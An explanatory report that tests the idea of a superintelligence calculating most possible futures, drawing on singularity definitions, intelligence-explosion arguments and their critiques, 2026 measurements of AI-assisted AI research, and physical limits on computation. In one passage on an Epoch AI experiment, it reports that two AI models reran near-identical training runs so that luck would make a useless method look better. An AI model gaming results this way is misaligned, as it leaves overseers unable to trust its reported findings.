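# The singularity as the point where a superintelligence can calculate most possible futures: assumptions and critiques

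## What does the claim say, and is it what "the singularity" means?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which minds more intelligent than any human first appear and humans lose control of technical change. Mathematicians were discussing the idea in the 1950s, science-fiction writers and futurists spread it from the 1980s onward, and by 2026 the heads of several AI companies were applying the word to their own time. The term has never had one agreed meaning. In one version, an AI at the singularity could calculate most possible future states of the world, choose one and act to bring it about. This report calls that claim the premise.

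The AI in the premise is a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. The other terms come from physics. A state is a full description of a system at one moment. In chess, it would list the square of every piece, whose turn it is, and a few other facts, such as whether each side can still castle. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in. A coarse-grained state keeps only chosen large-scale features and groups together all the detailed states that share them, which is enough for most purposes. For example, an engineer can record the temperature and pressure of the gas in a cylinder and ignore where each molecule is. "The price of wheat doubles next year" is a coarse-grained state of the world. An enormous number of detailed states fit it, and they can differ in other ways, such as the weather in Peru or what one person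 ate for breakfast.

### One claim, six assumptions

The idea of calculating the future is much older than computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of everything in it at a single moment, and can analyse all that data. Nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect, and it would know the future as fully as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it, which is why people need probability, the subject of the book in which the passage appears.

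Laplace's intellect calculates one future, because exact laws and a completely known present allow only one. The machine in the premise has to consider many. Some arise from gaps in its knowledge of the present, some may arise from chance in the laws of nature, and others arise from the machine's own options. Laplace's intellect only observes, but a machine that is to pick a future needs a separate forecast for each plan it might follow. The premise therefore requires less certainty than Laplace imagined, but many more forecasts.

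Taken apart, the premise combines six assumptions:

1. AI reaches this level by improving itself: it designs better AI, which designs better AI again. I. J. Good in 1965 and David Chalmers in 2010 gave the best-known arguments for such an intelligence explosion.
2. The machine has enough computing power to work through the possible futures before they arrive.
3. It knows the present well enough for its forecasts to start from the right place.
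4. It can foresee what people will do, what rival predictors will do and what it will do itself, including how each of them responds to the others' forecasts.
5. It can rank the outcomes, so that "choose one" has a definite answer.
6. It can act on its choice, which takes both the physical means and the ability to keep the world on course.

The premise holds only if all six do, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. In practice, one can easily be true without the others, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described Astra, an OpenAI model that had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That is strong evidence about machine reasoning, but it has little bearing on knowledge of the present, because a proof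 does not depend on measuring anything. Similarly, many governments have had great power to act but little foresight, and the same could be true of a machine.

### Most of which futures?

"Most possible future states" has at least four meanings, which a coin example can illustrate. Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten on average, and someone tosses it ten times. The detailed states are the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. The coarse-grained states are the eleven possible totals of heads, from zero to ten. "Most" could mean more than half of the states, or enough states to account for more than half of the probability. The table gives the smallest number of states needed in each of the four cases.

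| | Most by count | Most by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed states (1,024 exact sequences) | 513 sequences | 5 sequences |
| Coarse-grained states (11 totals) | 6 totals | 2 totals |

Five sequences are enough because the all-heads sequence alone has a probability of about 35% and each sequence with a single tail has almost 4%. Working through those five covers more than half of the probability but less than half a percent of the possible sequences. This gap widens very fast with more tosses.

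So the premise is a far stronger claim if it is about detailed states and counts than if it is about coarse-grained states and probabilities. There is also some reason to think the coarse version is a different kind of problem, not just a smaller one. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by one fixed rule. Some of these systems have no shortcut to the detailed pattern, so finding the state at step one million requires running a million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless built coarser automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the small-scale detail. This proves that coarse prediction can work where detailed prediction fails, but an automaton is much simpler than an economy, and the result leaves open whether coarse prediction works for the features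 of the world that a planner would care about.

Reading "most" by probability is a problem, though, because how probable a future is depends on what the machine does. The end of malaria by some date may be very unlikely if everybody carries on as now but close to certain under one particular plan. A machine that examined only the futures that are likely anyway would miss it. To be usable, the premise must therefore be roughly that, for each plan open to it, the machine can forecast the large-scale outcomes that hold most of the probability under that plan. Even this version leaves out unlikely disasters, which a careful planner would want to foresee.

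### What people have meant by "the singularity"

The word came into use in a different sense. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) traces it to a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. They had discussed how technical progress kept accelerating and seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Von Neumann appears to have been thinking of ordinary progress happening faster.

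For Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, the singularity was essentially the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He thought it could come about through computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology, and he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Once it happened, "our old models must be discarded". As evidence for this, he cited science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully. They had once been able to place their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future" within their readers' lifetimes.

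The futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the word its widest audience and used it in a rather different sense, for an event that can be dated by extending exponential trends. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, summarises the forecast in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*: AI reaches human level around 2029, and people and computers essentially merge around 2045. In a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the old rate.

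Vinge's wall and Kurzweil's chart are hard to reconcile, as the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) explained. He distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claim of Kurzweil's school, Accelerating Change, is that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions with fair precision. The core claim of Vinge's school, Event Horizon, is that smarter minds will make the future much weirder than gadgets could. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar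 size, so the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction.

The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that we can predict what happens after superhuman minds arrive, contrary to the Event Horizon school, and that those minds will not speed up the trend, contrary to the Intelligence Explosion school.

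Yudkowsky also complained about definitions with no clear consequences, such as an old one that placed the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. A thesis needs premises and conclusions as well as a definition. The premise about foresight does have consequences, since a good deal would follow from a machine that could choose the future from a list of possibilities. But none of the three schools includes this premise, and whether such a machine would exist at the point where any of them places the singularity is a separate question.

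The narrowest meaning is mathematical. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves "singularity" for an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and repeats an argument, which Hutter credits to Ray Solomonoff, for how computing speed might do this. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Then AIs that think at the speed of their own hardware take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. Now they run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year by the calendar, the one after that six months, then three months. The waiting times add up to

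2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years. The first n doublings take 4 − 4/2ⁿ years, so the speed after t years is 4/(4 − t) times the starting speed. This multiple has no finite value at t = 4. If the doubling time were fixed at two years, growth would be exponential and the multiple would be 2^(t/2), which is finite at every date.

| Years elapsed | Shrinking doubling times | Fixed doubling time of two years |
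|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | no finite value | 4 |

The two columns look alike at first, then diverge. With shrinking doubling times, the tenth doubling comes about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and the twentieth about two minutes before it. With a fixed doubling time, the tenth comes after twenty years and the twentieth after forty. In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the level already reached. In the runaway case, it is proportional to the square of that level, which makes the curve grow to infinity in a finite time.

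Hutter thinks that the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in this strict sense. However, present computers are so far below the physical limits that turning a planet into the best computers physics allows would be a reasonable approximation to one. Even infinite computing power would not by itself let a machine calculate most possible futures, because the machine would still have to find out where everything is.

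AI executives use the word more loosely than any of these authors. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that "we are past the event horizon" and described the singularity as happening bit by bit, along "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That is a fair description of an exponential curve, but an exponential has no singularity, because it has the same shape wherever one stands on it and so no year on it is special. In July 2026 Altman said in a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the term as the threshold at which AI can improve itself.

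Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind closed a product launch in May 2026 by saying the world was in the foothills of the singularity. He then told Semafor that, as he interprets the word, it "means the era that we're in" (*Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*). A few months earlier he had used it for the arrival of full artificial general intelligence, according to Digital Today's *Google DeepMind CEO says world at start of singularity, renews AGI vision*. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that any single moment will deserve the name, because intelligence has many dimensions and machines advance along them at different rates. If he is right, this matters for the premise too, because machines may not become superhuman at reasoning, measuring, forecasting people and acting at the same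 time.

No established author seems to define the singularity by the power to calculate futures. The premise combines Laplace's intellect, Good's self-improving machine and Vinge's name for the result. *Will AI take over?*, published in The Conversation, comes closest, stating that an unstoppable AI of the "singularity" kind would "by definition" need to predict the future accurately. It presents this as a reason for doubt, given the randomness of quantum theory. But the definitions from von Neumann to Hutter don't include this requirement, and an intelligence explosion could happen among machines that forecast the world only moderately well.

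Vinge's essay contains part of the premise. He argues that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which uses the world itself as its simulator. People can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster, and machines would run the same kind of simulation much faster still. This is a claim about trying out alternatives quickly, which is different from trying most of them. A chess player who considers ten times as many moves per minute still considers almost none of the possible games.

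### Unpredictable to people, predictable to the machine

The premise oddly applies Vinge's word to the point where prediction succeeds, although he used it for the point where prediction fails. The obvious way to reconcile the two uses is to say that past a certain point people can no longer foresee events but the machine can.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any person. A human opponent cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could do so reliably could play as well as Stockfish. But the opponent can predict with great confidence that Stockfish will win. A stronger program would make the moves harder to predict and the win more certain.

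Yampolskiy turns the first half of this into a short proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction by an unassisted human mind. A beginner with a second copy of Stockfish, running under identical settings, could predict the first copy's moves without understanding them, and anyone who knows the rules could predict a move unaided when only one is legal. Yampolskiy also accepts that people may still do better than chance.

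Two replies to Vinge, both quoted by Yampolskiy, suggest that people may be able to predict a good deal past the singularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that a superintelligence would spread through space at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light, that competing agents would obey economic logic, and that the world would settle into whatever arrangement best served the values of those in charge. Somebody who knew those values could then forecast the arrangement. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, pointed out that the laws of physics would still rule out some futures, whatever minds existed. These are forecasts of coarse-grained states, like the forecast that Stockfish will win a chess game. Bostrom's forecasts are also only as good as their assumptions about what a superintelligence would want. Stockfish is an unusually easy case because everybody knows its goal.

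So "unpredictable to us, predictable to it" is at least consistent, since the same future can be opaque to one observer and clear to another. Chess makes the first part plausible but does much less to support the second. According to a footnote to the Stockfish example, the whole space of possible games is not known even to Stockfish, although the rules fully determine it. The program examines a tiny part of that space, drops most lines early and estimates the value of the positions where it stops. Its search assumes that the opponent will play the replies Stockfish rates best, which is not a forecast in any ordinary sense, and if a human player blunders instead, the program wins sooner. The clearest available example of a superhuman planner that people cannot follow therefore succeeds without calculating most possible futures. It also works with every piece visible and rules that never change,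 conditions that the world does not offer.

The reconciliation has a second weakness, which comes from Vinge's own reasoning. According to the encyclopedia of the online forum LessWrong, his argument is that a predictor must be at least as smart as the agent it predicts. This rule would also limit the machines in an intelligence explosion, since each one builds a smarter one. Yampolskiy quotes a version of it called Vinge's Principle, under which an agent that designs another agent, or modifies its own code, has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the result will do. If the rule is sound, a machine in the middle of the explosion cannot foresee in detail a future that its successors will shape. The premise would have to apply to a machine at the end of the process, with no smarter successor on the way and no equal whose choices it must also foresee. Someone could reject the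 rule, perhaps because coarse forecasts of Bostrom's kind are good enough, but then people could also foresee some of what lies beyond the singularity, and it would be much less opaque to them than Vinge claims.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for the idea of smart contracts, raised a different objection to defining the singularity as the point past which nobody can predict. By that definition, he argued, the stock market is already an ongoing, rolling singularity, and so are most aspects of the weather and many quantum events. Futurists already have a poor record of prediction, so an unpredictable future would not be new.

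One reply is that individual outcomes in markets and weather are unpredictable, but long-run averages are roughly predictable. Investors don't know next Tuesday's share prices, but they know roughly how shares have grown over decades and how often they crash. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Lisbon on a given day two years from now, but the season's temperature range is known, and scientists disagree about global warming by only a few degrees. Vinge claims that the singularity would make the averages unpredictable too, so that we could not say whether economic growth after it would be two percent or two thousand percent, or whether there would still be people to benefit from it.

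This answers the share-price example, but Szabo had better ones. Hardly anyone in the 1440s foresaw a society in which most people could read, and creatures without language could not have foreseen life with it. In both cases the models themselves failed, yet historians do not call these changes singularities. Vinge would probably have accepted the language example, since his essay compares the singularity to the rise of humankind. But then the singularity is set apart by its cause, the appearance of minds greater than human ones, and not by the failure of human forecasts, which is an effect that other upheavals share.

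Szabo's weather example is a stronger objection to the premise than to Vinge. Stockfish is unpredictable because it is the better player, so a still better player could predict its moves, but the weather is not unpredictable because of superior intelligence. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had a term for cases like this in the nineteenth century, long before von Neumann spoke of a singularity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes Maxwell's "singular points", at which a cause too small to notice decides between large effects. His examples are a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, the spark that sets a forest alight, and the little word that starts a war. Maxwell wrote that prediction "becomes impossible" at such a point. This is because the cause is so small, and a superintelligence that cannot measure it is no better able to predict the effect than Maxwell was.

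## Could AI improve itself into such a machine?

The argument that AI could do this dates to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be a better designer than the people who made it and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

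This leaves open whether anybody will build the first machine and how big each step would be. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took up both points. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

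1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise applies only if no nuclear war, ban, loss of interest or other obstacle stops the builders. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could hold even if the change didn't feel like an explosion to the people living through it.

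Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people could in principle simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Few people now dispute the first premise.

The second premise depends on how people build AI. Parents already produce human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to make each generation of children more intelligent than the last. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, because making the simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers expects AI to come from a method that people can extend, such as machine learning, by improving the algorithm and training for longer.

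The third premise makes Good's argument precise. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some ratio, and every machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio. Then enough steps lead to superintelligence, and a hundred may be more than enough. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

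### What each step has to yield

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that thesis. It assigns the first AI+ an intelligence of 1 and superintelligence an intelligence of 100, and it assumes the first improvement is 10%. The columns differ only in what happens to the percentage afterwards.

| Generation | Constant gain (10% each time) | Growing gain (10%, 11%, 12.1%, …) | Gain that halves (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | Gain that shrinks slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, …) |
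|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 134 | 1.21 | 1.42 |

The machines reach 100 in the 49th generation with a constant gain and in the 20th with a growing gain. If the gain halves each generation, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, they never exceed about 1.21. In the last column, the gain in generation n is 10% divided by n. This series has no ceiling, but it would need some 60 billion billion generations to reach 100, so showing that intelligence can grow without limit does not show that there will be superintelligence.

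The table doesn't show how long the generations take. At one generation a month, 49 generations take about four years, and at one a year they take about half a century. Chalmers treats faster thinking as logically separate from better thinking, although the two would work well together. If every generation is 10% more intelligent and also twice as fast, each takes half as long as the last, as Hutter described, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers, like Hutter, expects physical limits to stop this process early.

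### Will the gains hold up?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence but disputes the assumption that fast growth will last. Some versions of the hypothesis require extremely fast growth. In a model by Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that such a claim needs very strong evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough. World population, for example, grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

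Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is the example of Turing. He suggests that Turing's ability as a designer was not so far above the average person's, yet Turing produced the computer while the average person produced nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design a computer, which many of Turing's contemporaries may have lacked even if they were more intelligent than Turing.

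Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Artificial researchers would face the same shortage of easy ideas.

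The best reply also draws on the chip figures. Transistor counts kept doubling because firms kept adding researchers and money. In an intelligence explosion, the AI being improved also does the research, so growth depends on whether its research capacity rises faster than the difficulty of improving it. Suppose each doubling of AI's capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the rate at which AI does research. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, and growth keeps accelerating. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research, it takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and growth slows down. The evidence from drugs and chips doesn't show which case describes AI research, because neither does research by itself.

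If machines speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but a bottleneck keeps the last tenth at its old speed, the whole process goes only ten times faster. Thorstad has in mind bottlenecks such as mines, chip factories and power stations, which nobody will quickly make thousands of times more efficient. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would mean a decade of progress every year. The slow tenth may also shrink, because researchers who are short of computers can look for methods that need fewer experiments.

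Thorstad's last point is that exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Part of this comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. This explanation does not apply to weather forecasts, because their errors are measured in degrees, which are not a logarithmic scale. That is a problem for the premise, since weather prediction is the most like calculating the future of the five tasks.

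Better algorithms, like more computing power, make models more capable. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of it could slow the search for better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared trend lines on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, apparently due to models that reason step by step before answering. This counts against the idea that returns are already fading, but not against Thorstad's view that they eventually will.

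In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years, but no runaway growth, because people might have to program much of it painfully themselves. If so, a machine that can calculate most possible futures could arrive without an intelligence explosion. Walsh also gives his own version of the halving series, in which each generation improves by half as much as the last, so the system never more than doubles its intelligence.

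Some of Walsh's other arguments have fairly good answers. He borrows Vinge's point that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, but Chalmers's argument doesn't rest on speed. Walsh also asks why human intelligence, one point on a range that runs from cockroaches upwards, should be the tipping point. It need not be, because the tipping point depends on the ability to do AI research. Human level is a natural marker only because humans have been doing that research until now.

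Walsh's strongest argument is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. By 2016 deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but recognising speech had done nothing to improve deep learning, and every improvement to the algorithms had come from people. This was true when he wrote it, and ten years later it can be checked again.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

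Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude carries out. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level of collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous. The rise is large enough to take seriously, but Claude models were assessing Claude's own work, and the share of tasks Claude leads doesn't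 show how fast development is moving.

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on the assessment with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over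 the next year. Outsiders cannot properly check the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A twofold speed-up may sound modest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why it isn't. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

- A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow two to three times as fast for capability to advance twice as fast.
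- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, and output varies with the square root of each, then doubling or tripling output with the same computers takes four to nine times the labour.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the figure up to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits. But the square root is an assumption, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required speed-up of labour at around five times, while an earlier estimate from Anthropic implied about forty. The gap comes largely from disagreement about Thorstad's bottlenecks, specifically about how much of AI research consists of waiting for computers.

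*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that at the end of November 2026 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The lab had just released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), he stopped short of claiming that this loop runs on its own, as the loop in Good's argument does.

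In one experiment, AI models did poorly at AI research when they worked without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, which was run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training method. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had evidently memorised the human paper, did better but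 still fell short of the human method. The experiment covered only one task, and newer models have since replaced Sol and Fable 5. Owen and Bye stress how fast progress has been.

These findings are compatible because AI can save researchers a great deal of time without being able to replace them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same situation. It announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. So Walsh's claim that AI does nothing to improve AI no longer holds. Whether the gains will grow, hold steady or shrink is much less clear, because one doubling of pace at one company is too little data to show a trend, and all the columns in the table start with the same 10%.

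Forecasters disagree widely about how the curve will continue. Cotra's "naive extrapolation", in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and found near-full automation of its research plausible by the end of 2027 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Others doubt that progress will accelerate like this. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) is sceptical of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and Thorstad argued in 2024 that a sustained intelligence explosion deserved little credence without much stronger evidence. The record so far gives little reason for confidence in either direction. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress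 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### More capable at what?

If the earliest of these dates is right, machines would become enormously better at whatever the loop improves, but that may not include foresight. Chalmers's argument needs only one ability that amplifies itself, not a single quantity called intelligence. Programming is an example, because a system that is better at it is also better at building systems that are better still. Any other ability would explode only to the extent that it improves along with the self-amplifying one. Chalmers found this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. Forecasting the world also depends on such a link, since being excellent at forecasting harvests doesn't enable a system to build a better forecaster.

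Chalmers also assumes that a large enough gain in the first ability always produces some gain in the second. This can fail for forecasting. The bent coin from earlier lands heads nine times in ten. Someone who knows only that record does best by always guessing heads, and is right nine times in ten. A machine a million times more intelligent can do no better with the same record. To improve on it, the machine would have to measure the toss, which takes a camera rather than more intelligence. Even measurement does not always help. Walsh notes that nobody can know for certain when a radioactive atom will decay.

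Good and Chalmers define their machines by comparison with people. Whether a machine could calculate most possible futures depends instead on how many futures there are, how fast small errors grow and how much of the present anyone can measure. A machine that surpassed people would not necessarily be able to do it. Humans, for example, can predict eclipses centuries ahead, which mice cannot, but they are no better than mice at predicting next week's lottery numbers.

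## Is there enough computing power to work through the possible futures?

With b options at every step, there are b^d possible courses of action over d steps. Someone who picks one of ten options each day has 100 possible courses after two days, a million after six, and 10^120 (a 1 followed by 120 zeros) after 120 days. Ten options a day is a low estimate for a machine meant to steer the world, since a typical chess position offers about 35 moves.

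The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated that all the matter in the universe can have performed about 10^120 elementary operations, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1, since the big bang. A computer made of the whole universe and running for all that time could therefore have spent one operation on each course, which is too few to evaluate any of them. The example uses 120 days to make the two figures match, but another length would make little difference, because a computer a billion times more powerful would get only nine days further.

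Even b^d undercounts the possible plans, because a sensible plan depends on what happens along the way. If the planner learns the answer to one yes-or-no question each evening, the plan needs a choice for one situation on the first day, two on the second, four on the third and so on, for a total of 127 situations in a week. With ten options in each situation, there are 10^127 possible plans for the week.

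### What physics allows

Lloyd's estimate for the universe rests on limits that apply to any computer. He calculates these limits in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* for an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre.

A computer's energy limits its speed. Flipping a bit means moving a physical system from one state to a clearly different one, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, which gets shorter as the system's energy rises. A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If the laptop could use its entire mass as energy, it would reach 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Adding processors doesn't raise this total, because each one gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

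Memory has a limit too. A system that can be in N different states can store log₂ N bits, or about 10^31 bits for the laptop. At that limit, its memory would look like a billion-degree plasma, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion.

Erasing a bit also releases a minimum amount of heat. A computer can in principle avoid erasing anything, unless it has to correct its own errors. Even with one error in ten billion operations, the laptop would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. The speed of light sets another limit. While a signal crosses the laptop, each bit has time to flip about ten billion times, so the machine can reach full speed only on work that splits into many nearly independent parts.

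Lloyd calculates the figure for the universe by taking the energy of all the matter whose light has had time to reach us, converting it into operations per second and multiplying by the age of the universe. The result is roughly (t/t_P)², where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. The table converts some of Lloyd's figures into days of planning, assuming ten options a day and one operation per course of action.

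| Computer | Operations | Days covered |
|---|---|---|
| All computers built up to about 2001 | 2 × 10^31 at most | 31 |
| A kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit per atomic nucleus, for a year | 3 × 10^47 | 47 |
| The one-kilogram laptop at the physical limit, for a year | 2 × 10^58 | 58 |
| The mass of the Earth at the physical limit, for a year | 10^83 | 83 |
| The whole universe to date | 10^120 | 120 |

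From the top row to the bottom, computing power grows by a factor of almost 10^89 and the planning period by a factor of four. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm can find one marked item among N in about √N steps, which would only double each planning period in the last column, raising the universe's to 240 days.

Lloyd's 10^120 is also the smallest number of operations that a direct simulation of the universe's whole history would need. A machine inside the universe has only part of the universe's energy, so it cannot run such a simulation as fast as events happen, let alone faster. This rules out the most literal form of the premise, in which the machine calculates detailed states of everything.

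### Counting only the likely futures

Reading "most" by probability shrinks the task, as the bent coin showed over ten tosses. Over 100 tosses the same coin, which lands heads nine times in ten, has 2^100 possible sequences. Just over half of them would be about 2^99, but by probability far fewer are enough:

| Share of the probability | Sequences needed |
|---|---|
| More than half | about 2^43 |
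| 90% | about 2^55 |
| 99% | about 2^63 |

So 99% of the probability lies in fewer than one in a hundred billion of the sequences. Information theory has a quick way to estimate such numbers. A toss of a fair coin carries one bit of uncertainty, but a toss of this coin carries only

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

A hundred tosses carry 47 bits, which suggests that nearly all the probability lies in roughly 2^47 sequences. The table shows that this estimate is rough for a hundred tosses, but the error in the exponent shrinks relative to the exponent itself as the number of tosses grows.

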